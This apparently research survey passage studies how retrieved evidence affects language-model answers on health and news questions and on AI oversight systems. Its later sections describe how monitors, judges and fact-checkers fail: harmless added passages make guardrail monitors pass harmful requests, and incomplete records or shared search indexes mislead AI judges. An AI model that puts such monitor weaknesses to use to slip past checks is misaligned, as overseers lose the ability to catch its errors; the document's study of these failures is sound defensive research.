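Two of their three test collections come from TREC's 2021 and 2022 Health Misinformation tracks. Each query concerns whether a treatment works for a condition. *Dr ChatGPT, tell me what I want to hear* (2023), which reused 100 of these topics, gives the example "Does apple cider vinegar work to treat ear infections?" The organisers based the correct answers on current medical practice.

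TREC's assessors labelled whether each document is on topic, looks credible, and agrees with medical consensus. The labels combine into a grade from −2 to 2. Suppose the consensus is that vinegar doesn't help with a particular condition. A polished page that explains why gets a high positive grade, and an equally polished page that recommends vinegar gets the lowest grade. Assessors judging only relevance would rate the two pages equally.

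The third collection, from the European evaluation campaign CLEF in 2016, has trustworthiness scores from 0 to 100 instead. Carrera and colleagues converted them to the TREC scale, turning scores below 10 into −2 and scores from 10 to 19 into −1. Under this broader definition, more than half of the relevant documents in the CLEF collection count as harmful, while many queries in the TREC collections have fewer than 20 harmful documents.

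The quantity to predict is "compatibility harmful", the rank-biased overlap between the search results and a reference list that puts the most harmful documents first. If p is 0.9 and the only harmful page in the results is the worst one known, the score is 0.26 when that page is ranked first and 0.07 when it is fifth.

A low score for harmful compatibility can mean that a search was safe or that it found nothing. *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022) scores several systems on both harmful and helpful compatibility. The system with the lowest harmful score, 0.022, had a helpful score of only 0.006, so it had retrieved almost nothing of either kind. Another system scored 0.095 for harmful pages and 0.136 for helpful ones, and would probably serve a patient better.

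### Rating the query before the search

Carrera and colleagues compared six classical pre-retrieval predictors, based on word rarity and frequency, with ratings from GPT-4o, which saw the query but no documents. In one version, GPT-4o rated how controversial the query was on a scale from 1 to 5. In another, it first rated the query's ambiguity, the polarization of likely search results, potential misinformation, and conflicting information, and then gave an overall rating. The researchers also tested each of these four ratings as a separate predictor.

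The table gives Pearson's correlation with compatibility harmful, first for BM25 and then for BM25 followed by a neural reranker called MiniLM:

| Predictor | TREC 2021 | TREC 2022 | CLEF 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum IDF | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.19 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 0.21 |
| Maximum SCQ | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.37 / 0.29 |
| Simplified clarity | 0.15 / 0.13 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.14 |
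| GPT-4o, controversy only | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.22 | 0.31 / 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, controversy after the four factors | 0.33 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.20 |
| GPT-4o, ambiguity | 0.27 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conflicting information | 0.37 / 0.35 | 0.41 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.20 |

On the TREC collections, none of the classical predictors has a statistically significant Pearson correlation, and GPT-4o's ratings do better on this measure. Carrera and colleagues attribute the classical predictors' better results on CLEF to how common harmful documents are there. These predictors estimate how easily a search will find pages on the topic. If half of those pages are harmful, a search that finds more of them also finds more harmful ones, but if harmful pages are rare, the estimate is a poor guide to how many the search will find. CLEF's longer queries may also favour predictors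 that use the maximum over the query's words rather than the average.

The evidence for GPT-4o's advantage is weaker than it appears in the table. On the 2021 collection, a Pearson correlation of 0.353 is significant and one of 0.345 isn't, which implies that the calculation used only about 32 queries. With that many queries, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.35 runs from roughly 0 to 0.62. Spearman's correlation also gives different results for BM25 on that collection. Average IDF and simplified clarity reach 0.32 and 0.34, while GPT-4o's ratings range from 0.13 to 0.31. GPT-4o's clearest advantage is on the 2022 collection with BM25, where its ambiguity rating has a Spearman correlation of 0.58 and no classical predictor exceeds 0.19.

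Reranking with MiniLM lowers most of the correlations, probably because it changes which harmful pages rank near the top and the predictions can't account for the change.

Carrera and colleagues also plotted predictions against actual scores. The predictions were fairly stable for queries with many harmful results and widely scattered for queries with few. They find this encouraging because the predictors are most reliable where the risk is highest. However, a deployed system doesn't know in advance which group a query belongs to. Because predictions for safe queries are scattered, some of those queries will get high danger ratings, and if most queries are safe, most of the warnings could be false alarms.

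Still, some of the danger can be predicted from the query. GPT-4o probably learned in training which treatments people argue about, and neither word counts nor retrieval scores contain that information. Carrera and colleagues propose that a search system could use such a rating to warn the user, suggest another wording, or send the query to a collection with stricter quality control.

The wording of a query can also affect which pages a search retrieves. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) examined Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, and Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers. Questions that assumed opposite views of a treatment, such as "Why is hysterectomy safe?" and its opposite, retrieved significantly different sources, which reinforced each question's assumption. If a predictor detected a loaded question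 before the search, the system could also search for a neutral version.

### From harmful results to harmed answers

Query harmfulness prediction assesses only the search results. Whether a harmful page makes an answer worse depends on the other pages in the prompt and on the language model, which may have learned the correct information in training.

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with pages from the TREC health collections. Its 920 test cases come from 81 yes-or-no questions, and each case has one page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The pages average about 2,300 words, so they are much closer to real search results than the single sentences in MISLEADQA. Each model answered with no page, with one page, and with both pages in either order. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of retrieved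 pages that would have to be right for retrieval to match the closed-book result if every search returned exactly one page.

| Reader | Closed-book | Right page | Wrong page | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% | 94.5% | 81.1% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 83.3% | 78.8% | 71% |
| Meditron3-8B (medical) | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% | 79.6% | 79.8% | 71% |
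| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% | 59.6% | 54.4% | None |

The same mixture of pages can therefore help one model and harm another. If half of all searches returned a wrong page, GPT-4o would gain about 3.5 points on average and GPT-4.1-mini would lose 11. Llama did worse even with the right page, so retrieval would not help it however often the right page came back. A predictor of harmful results would need a different threshold for each of these models to decide whether to use the context.

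Both GPT models did better when the right page came first, directly after the question, which fits the MISLEADQA results. With both pages in the prompt, GPT-4o beat its closed-book accuracy in either order, so context that includes a harmful page is not necessarily misleading.

A program that always answered "no" would come within a few points of the closed-book scores, because the right answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases. The prompts told the models to answer from the context, which probably increased the effect of the wrong pages. Commercial models have also improved a good deal since GPT-4o.

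Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, tested models with pages from the 2020 and 2021 TREC collections that assessors had marked as helpful or harmful, and with pages that a language model had written to look credible while misleading the reader. They worded each question neutrally, in line with the right answer, and against it. The model-written pages made answers agree with the medical consensus much less often, but the models largely kept their accuracy when helpful pages were also present. The models resisted falsehoods about COVID-19 better than other health falsehoods, which the researchers suggest is due to training after pre-training. This may be another case where the subject of the question partly indicates the risk.

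Neither team calculated a predictor for its questions. The TREC topics have harmfulness ratings from one study and measured answers from others, so someone could test the ratings as a predictor by correlating them with the change in each reader's answers.

### Google's health summaries

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, to Google's search engine in September 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. GPT-4.1 graded each overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. The overviews received 38.2% of the available points, mostly because they left out information. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness.

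For some questions, the physicians listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained such a claim. These questions are more likely than most to get bad advice, so the rate for all health searches is probably lower.

The overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's top five ordinary search results. Compared with those results, they relied more on commercial health publishers and less on government and academic sites, and their sources did worse on four of six credibility criteria, such as whether a page names an author with credentials.

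Agnoli and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported what the overviews stated. After correcting for the automated checker's errors, they estimate that 56.7% of cited statements were supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview told the parent to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The accuracy of the overviews showed no relationship with how well their sources supported them. We would expect this if some overviews repeat poor pages and others add correct facts from the model's training. A predictor that looks only at whether the context supports an answer may therefore not predict whether the answer is correct. However, the checker agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements, so its errors may hide a weak relationship.

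Overviews without sources were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). These questions also tended to be longer. Agnoli and colleagues could not turn off retrieval, so their results don't show whether Gemini, the model behind the overviews, would have given better or worse advice without it.

### Chatbots and the news

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, regularly tests the leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), it presents each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone with malicious intent. With ten chatbots, that makes 300 responses per audit.

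In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), the share of chatbot responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames live web search, which let the chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to unreliable sites.

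The same figures imply that correct responses rose from 51% to 65%, while false responses rose by 17 points and refusals fell by 31. Grading that counts refusals as wrong would show a gain of 14 points. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and a refusal counts as zero, the result is a net loss of 3 points. NewsGuard's audit can't isolate the effect of search, because the companies also replaced their models during the year and the ten claims tested were different.

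The rate has since fallen. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, which repeated false claims in more than 28% of responses. Each audit uses ten claims, so a few unusually persuasive ones could account for the drop.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a comparison that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. One was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russian forces had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines.

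The chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search results. NPR counted a search as a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above the search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the narratives, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

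This is the closest any of these audits comes to a control group, but it compares a chatbot with a list of links, not with the same chatbot without search. A Google spokesperson objected that such questions are rare and that many "failed" responses gave useful context. The objection is fair for overall error rates but matters less for prediction, because a predictor has to find the unusual questions on which context misleads the model.

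#### Errors with reliable sources

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger audit with questions that audiences had asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 responses and found a significant problem in 45%, most often with sourcing (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its responses, and no other assistant exceeded 37%.

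Most of the prompts asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, so many of these errors arose even though reliable pages were available. That instruction may have caused some of the sourcing errors by leading assistants to credit a broadcaster whose pages they had not found. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the response presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as fact. A filter that trusts established publishers would have let that segment through.

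Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of responses to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant problem, compared with 9% of responses to a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The EBU and BBC suggest that assistants have trouble with fast-moving stories, detailed figures and timelines with many actors. These properties are often clear from the question, as controversy is in health queries, so a model could rate them before searching. But the same questions might be hard even without search, in which case the rating would predict poor answers better than it predicted negative gain.

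In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with a significant problem fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, although the companies had released several newer models by then.

### The same model with and without search

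Developers can run the comparison that outside auditors can't. OpenAI published error rates for GPT-5's reasoning version on three sets of prompts that call for long factual answers. The figures come from its charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*:

| Test | Without browsing | With browsing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
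| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

Search lowered the error rate on all three tests, but the averages don't show how many answers got worse. The 2.7-point drop on FActScore could mean that search removed 2.7 points of errors and added none, or that it removed 3.2 and added 0.5.

Even a perfect predictor could only remove the errors that remain when the model always searches, so on these tests it would lower the error rate by at most one percentage point. It could help more on real conversations. On a sample of ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, OpenAI reports that 4.5% of the same model's claims were incorrect and 4.8% of its responses contained a major error. Some of those errors have nothing to do with retrieved context, so a predictor could not remove them all. A good predictor could help much more on the questions that NewsGuard chooses, where a quarter or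 more of responses fail.

Search helps most when the model can't know the answer. In Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), a comparison of commercial search products, four models from 2026 gained between 34 and 76 percentage points from search. The gap between the most and least accurate models was 48 points without search and under 6 when they used the same search service. This is a vendor's test, so the size of the gains should be treated with caution. But the pattern fits the formula for expected gain, since a model that answers almost nothing correctly without search has almost no correct answers that search could spoil. For questions like these, a simple rule such as "search if the question concerns a recent event" would capture most of the benefit.

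Even with search, a model can also make errors when reading its sources. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a benchmark by Fan and colleagues that checks whether a cited source exists and whether it contains what the model attributes to it. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of wrong references from 38.6% to 7%, and its rate of unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%, a proportionally smaller reduction.

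Other developers publish only half of the comparison. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary, Anthropic ran its factual tests of Claude Mythos Preview without web search. The model answered 60.1% of the questions correctly on the hardest set, but this closed-book accuracy doesn't measure what search would add.

### When reliable pages are missing

Deployed assistants fail less often than the laboratory results for false text suggest. They failed roughly a quarter of the time in the 2026 audits. This is close to the 21% of wrong answers in MISLEADQA when true and false statements appeared together, and far below the 75% for a false statement alone. The audits and the experiment measure different things, but the rates may be similar because a live search usually returns true and false pages together. Newer assistants can also search again, and some comment on the reliability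 of their sources. When researchers asked about a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

The danger is greatest where no reliable page exists, a situation researchers call a data void. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found little evidence that Russian sites had deliberately shaped chatbots' answers by flooding the web, and concluded that chatbots referred to these sites mainly because of gaps in reliable information. Their analysis was small, but other observers describe the same pattern. According to Lawfare, chatbots did well on the Bucha massacre, which many outlets covered in several languages, and badly on less prominent stories with little credible coverage. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools give inaccurate information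 more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

Publishing a correction doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims before and after it published its own articles on them, and multiple models gave misinformation both times.

Classical query performance predictors would probably be most misleading in a data void. An invented scandal tends to involve unusual names, which raise IDF, and the pages that repeat it resemble one another, which raises clarity and coherence.

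The sites that pages come from may be a better signal. NPR checked the links that chatbots cited against databases of state-controlled and state-aligned media. Such sites appeared more often in responses when Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a narrative than when it succeeded. A system could run this check after the search and before the model writes. However, NPR reported the pattern for only one chatbot, and it checked the links in finished answers, which may differ from the pages Claude had read. Chatbots generally show users only the sources they cite, so an outside auditor would need the developer to supply the full retrieved context to test this predictor.

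## Oversight systems that check AI with retrieved evidence

People can't read everything that AI systems write, so developers use other AI models to check it and send some cases to human reviewers. A checker often has to judge facts it didn't learn in training, so many of these systems retrieve evidence first. If that evidence is misleading, the checker can pass a false claim or reject a true one.

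### A fact-checker that searches for each claim

Search-based fact-checkers mostly follow the pattern of FActScore, a 2023 method that splits an answer into single claims and checks each one against a knowledge source. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba et al., 2026) illustrates the task with the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". The checker needs three passages, stating that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is a city in France.

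Suppose there is also an Alder in Belgium. If the search returns a passage about the Belgian town, the checker may reject a true claim. If Mira came from the Belgian town and the search returns a passage about the French one, the checker may pass a false claim. Either error can happen even though every passage is true and close to the subject.

Pavlíček and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model check 293 claims, first against small collections that held only the evidence annotators had chosen, and then against full collections of Wikipedia passages or archived web pages. Each check used one search, and the model read up to eight passages.

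| Claims | Small collection | Full collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER, 100 claims based on Wikipedia | 81.0% | 62.0% |
| FEVER 2.0, 93 claims written to be difficult | 74.2% | 57.0% |
| AVeriTeC, 100 real-world claims | 65.0% | 36.0% |

On the two Wikipedia sets, the checker was right on 101 of the 128 claims that had evidence, both with the small collection and with all of Wikipedia. The whole drop in accuracy with all of Wikipedia came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The checker gave that verdict for 49 of them with the small collection and 14 with all of Wikipedia. For many of these claims, the small collection had nothing on the subject, while the full one supplied relevant pages that didn't settle the question, and the checker treated those pages as proof one way or the other. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, since the annotators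 could have missed evidence elsewhere in Wikipedia.

Search can still improve fact-checking a great deal. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated on a six-point scale. Models were scored by macro F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's uses of a rating that are correct) and recall (the share of claims with that rating that the model identifies), averaged over the ratings. Without search, the standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35. Two Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search, and they almost never cited a source.

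Summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised the best scores to 0.90. This is closer to an upper limit than a realistic result, because each summary included PolitiFact's verdict and the database covered every claim in the test. The search placed the matching summary among the first six results 98% of the time, so the models mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. GPT-4o's web search also linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its responses. Search would probably help less with claims that nobody has checked yet.

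### A judge given reference material

A model that grades answers, usually called a judge, often receives reference passages or a correct answer for comparison. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested whether judges notice that an answer cites an outdated document. The test used internet technical standards called RFCs because their publisher records which one replaced which.

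In a typical case, the question asks which document specifies a protocol on a given date, and the answer cites a standard that a newer one had already replaced. The judge sees the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, but no sentence stating that one replaced the other. It may also see a line from the record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half of the 48 replacements from this record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as in force.

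The table shows how many of these 24 outdated citations each judge caught. The last two columns give the number of false alarms on 48 correct answers, each of which cites a document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

| Judge | Texts only | Texts and incomplete record | Same, with a warning that the record is incomplete | False alarms with the record | False alarms with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
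| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 | 0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

The incomplete record led every judge to accept outdated citations that the judge had caught when given only the texts. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not restore the lost catches. With a complete record, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation, so the same kind of context that usually helps can mislead when it has a gap.

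Judges can also fail to follow a reference when they should. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade against them. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type. The judges mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the new reference, and they rarely did so when that reference agreed with their prior beliefs.

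In a deployed system, a judge with outdated knowledge might reject a true answer that the reference correctly supports. GPT-5 lost only about two points in the same test, which fits the earlier evidence that recent models follow context more readily. For these models, the more common problem may now be accepting a false claim because the reference is wrong.

### A monitor that looks up past cases

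Monitors screen content or requests against a policy. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a monitor that researchers at the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu built to moderate posts that stir up hostility between men and women. For each new post, CaseLaw retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000 labelled posts. A case votes for its label if its similarity to the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. If no case reaches its threshold, the post goes to a person.

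Updating the library is much quicker than retraining a model. When a policy revision changed the labels of 20% of the posts, CaseLaw's average precision across four risk levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. The precision of a language model that kept using examples with the old labels fell from 64.9% to 54.1%, so an outdated library can cause a monitor to reach wrong verdicts.

Mistakes in the library cause the same problem. Suppose nine of the 16 retrieved cases are near copies of one harmful post that a moderator wrongly labelled safe. They form the majority, so the new post passes. Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can amplify labelling errors in this way, and recommend keeping the cases distinct.

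Harmless text can also change a monitor's verdicts. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that screen user requests and AI responses for harmful content. Adding five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests changed the monitors' verdicts on 10.9% of the requests on average. About 72% of those changes were from right to wrong, so more harmful requests passed. A single passage was enough to produce most of the effect. Increasing the reasoning effort and telling the monitor about the added documents in its prompt helped only marginally.

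### A reviewer shown the sources

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI fact-checker that searched the web check sentences from Gemini's responses. The AI was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, and individual reviewers on 75.1%. The researchers then used the majority vote of human reviewers for only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. This raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when the reviewers also saw the AI's search results and quotations from the web.

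Reviewers who saw only search results and quotations were more accurate than unaided reviewers when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Reviewers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were less accurate than unaided reviewers when the AI was wrong. By a later round, unaided reviewers had become more accurate with practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered reviewers' accuracy.

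Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdicts on claims. Participants rated the retrieved documents as their most useful source of information, but consulted them less when the AI also gave a written explanation. They also tried to guess how reliable the sources were, although the researchers had hidden the sources' names.

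Neither experiment varied whether the evidence was true. If every quotation came from pages that repeated the same falsehood, a reviewer would have little reason to doubt the claim, and a clean list of quotations might even make it more convincing.

### What an advance warning could change

No study appears to have tested a predictor of retrieval gain inside an oversight system. The correlations and selection results in earlier sections come from question answering, so applying them to checkers is an inference.

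Two systems come close to predicting whether retrieved evidence will help or mislead the model. CaseLaw applies its rule for sending posts to a person after the search and before the verdict, but Lu and colleagues report accuracy only for the whole system, so the rule's benefit is unknown. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a "gate" that prompts the model, before the verdict, to judge whether the passages suffice and, if they don't, to choose what to search for next. The gate estimates only whether the evidence is sufficient, and their study has no closed-book condition to show whether the evidence made a verdict worse.

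#### Ten thousand checks

Misleading context is probably uncommon in most systems, and this makes warnings hard to use. Suppose a system makes 10,000 checks, and context is misleading in 5% of them. An invented predictor catches 60% of the misleading cases and wrongly flags 20% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misleading context | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Other context | 1,900 | 7,600 | 9,500 |
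| Total | 2,200 | 7,800 | 10,000 |

Only 300 of the 2,200 checks the predictor flags, or 14%, are misleading cases, and it misses another 200. It still does better than chance, since a random sample of 2,200 checks would contain about 110 misleading cases.

The predictor in this example is fairly good. If its scores for the two groups followed equally wide bell curves, it would rank a misleading case above a case from the other group 78% of the time. In a loosely similar task, the retrieval scores in Dong and colleagues' question-answering tests separated repaired from spoiled answers 71% to 76% of the time.

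The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common misleading context is. If only 1% of checks had misleading context, the same predictor would raise 2,040 flags, of which 60, or 3%, would be correct. If 20% of checks had it, 43% of flags would be correct. A predictor that seems useless for everyday questions might therefore work well in an area with many unreliable sources.

#### Four responses to a flag

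A system could search again. This mainly reduces errors that occur because the first search missed the evidence, and it requires more model calls. Pavlíček and colleagues' gate used 2.3 to 2.7 model calls per claim on the full collections, compared with 1.0 to 1.1 for a single search. Over the 293 claims, it corrected five verdicts and made five correct ones wrong. In a later run on a more stable server setup, it gained one to four points. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite FIRE, a system that repeatedly chooses between giving a verdict and searching again. Its developers found that forcing extra searches raised costs without improving accuracy.

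The invented example suggests why gains are hard to get. If the verdict is wrong in all 300 misleading cases and right in the other 1,900 flagged cases, a second search breaks even only if it corrects wrong verdicts at more than six times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong.

An oversight system could use a second source, such as a curated database. This reduces errors caused by false, outdated or missing pages in the first collection, but somebody has to build the second source and keep it current. DeVerna and colleagues found that adding PolitiFact summaries to GPT-4o's web search raised its score by another 0.16. The system also needs a rule for which source to trust when the two disagree, and a second source that covers the subject poorly can introduce new errors.

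The checker could abstain, which reduces both kinds of error. In the example, it would withhold 1,900 right verdicts to stop 300 wrong ones. Pavlíček and colleagues measured a similar trade-off with rules that replaced a verdict with "not enough information" when the model's reply didn't justify it. The rules replaced 24 verdicts in the small collections. Ten had been right, five had been wrong and became correct abstentions, and nine were wrong both before and after. For those nine, an unnecessary abstention may do less harm than a firm wrong verdict. A monitor that abstains still needs a default, because the system must either let the content through or block it.

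Finally, the system could **send the case to a person**. This reduces errors that the checker makes and the reviewer doesn't, but it takes time. Reviewers in the DeepMind experiment who saw search results and quotations made about 15 ratings per hour, so rating each of the 2,200 flagged cases once would take about 150 hours.

Under the same assumption as before, the checker is right on 86% of the flagged cases, so reviewers who judged those cases independently would have to be right more often than that to improve the result. In Jain and colleagues' study, individual reviewers were right on 75% of all sentences at first and 83% after practice. Sending sentences to people worked there because the AI was right on only 60.5% of the ones it sent.

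Jain and colleagues selected those sentences with a confidence score based on 50 finished ratings per sentence, so the score is a post-generation predictor. A predictor that ran before generation would save most of that computation, but it would also have to find a group of cases on which people do better than the checker.

### When the checker shares the answering model's sources

If a model relies on a false page, a checker that searches the same index may find the same page and confirm the answer. Suppose false pages mislead the model and the checker on 5% of 10,000 questions each. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 25 questions. If they share an index and use similar queries, both could be wrong on as many as 500, which is every question on which the model was misled.

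In Shah and colleagues' experiment, a simple lookup in the incomplete record would have caught none of the 24 outdated citations. Gemini, acting as the judge with both the texts and the record, caught only one, even though it had the evidence to catch more.

Switching to a different model may not be enough to get an independent opinion. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families the same passages for each claim. On 26 of the 215 claims with a firm reference verdict, at least seven of the ten abstained. This shows that judges reading the same passages don't provide independent opinions, but it doesn't isolate errors caused by shared evidence, because the passages may have been insufficient for some of these claims, or the labels debatable.

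A developer could give the judge a separate source or warn it about gaps in the record. With the warning, three of the four judges that Shah and colleagues tested again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but false alarms also returned. A developer could also run the judge with and without the record and examine the cases where its verdicts differ. For Gemini, the verdicts differed on 22 of the 24 outdated citations. This method requires two finished verdicts for every check.

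A predictor that runs before generation and relies on the shared index would have the same blind spot, because it could not detect a missing entry from the retrieval scores.

### When the collection or the checker changes

A fact-checker that does well on one dataset can fail on another. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, tested a system that split medical text into claims, retrieved ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million, and had GPT-5.4 give a verdict. On benchmarks of scientific and COVID-19 claims, its best F1 scores were roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On long answers to patients' questions, in which clinicians had marked the errors, its F1 score was 0.08.

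The system found 17% of the sentences with errors, and the F1 score implies that only about 6% of the sentences it flagged were ones the clinicians had marked. We would expect low precision when errors are rare, as in the invented example. Some of the other flagged sentences may have contained real errors that the clinicians missed.

In tests by She and colleagues, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-oss model was the second most stable of five monitors when screening requests, but the least stable when screening responses. A predictor fitted to a model in one role may therefore work poorly for the same model in another.

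These studies tested checkers, not predictors, but a trained predictor would face the same difficulty. A developer would therefore have to refit it on labelled cases from the system in use whenever something changed. If 5% of checks involve misleading context, finding 100 examples of it means labelling about 2,000 checks.

#### Guaranteed error rates

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns any score into a decision with a guaranteed average error rate. Suppose a predictor has scored 99 past checks with misleading context, with higher scores meaning more danger. A developer then flags every new check that scores at least as high as the tenth-lowest of the 99. If the next misleading check comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten places,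 so the system misses at most 10% of misleading checks on average.

This works even if the predictor is poor, but a poor predictor raises many false alarms. The developer could lower the invented predictor's threshold to catch 90% of the misleading cases. If its scores were bell-shaped, it would then wrongly flag about 57% of the other cases. Of the 5,900 flags in total, 450 would be correct.

Researchers have applied the method to several parts of retrieval-augmented generation. Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, use it before generation to keep only the retrieved passages with a high chance of coming from the correct source. They also propose measures of whether a given system suits the method. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that filtering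 the claims in finished answers substantially raised the share of answers whose remaining claims were all supported.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the new cases and the calibration cases could have come in any order. A new topic, a new retriever or a newly planted set of false pages breaks this assumption. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated on claims from a different source than the test claims and found that the share of answers meeting the factuality standard could fall below the promised level, especially when that level was high. Some scoring methods were more robust but had much lower power, which is the share of correct claims that survive the filter.

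The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) points out that the method can systematically fail on certain subgroups, which matters in fields such as medicine. For example, a system that catches 90% of misleading checks overall could catch 94% on common subjects and only 50% on the rarest tenth. Separate thresholds for each subject would help, but each one needs its own labelled cases.

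Recalibration can restore the guarantee after a shift, but it takes new labels, and the system has no guarantee until they arrive. A threshold also can't make up for missing evidence. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges that the method's premise about the evidence doesn't hold when retrieval fails, and that a stricter threshold can't compensate for an unreliable scorer.

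### When false evidence looks relevant

Relevance scores don't measure whether retrieved evidence is true, in oversight systems or in question answering. In Shah and colleagues' test, 33 of the 48 replaced standards had almost the same title as their replacements, so an outdated document would score about as high on relevance as the current one. In CaseLaw, giving a case the wrong label doesn't change its similarity to a new post.

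In tests by She and colleagues, four of the five monitors changed slightly more of their verdicts on AI responses when the added passages were relevant than when they were random.

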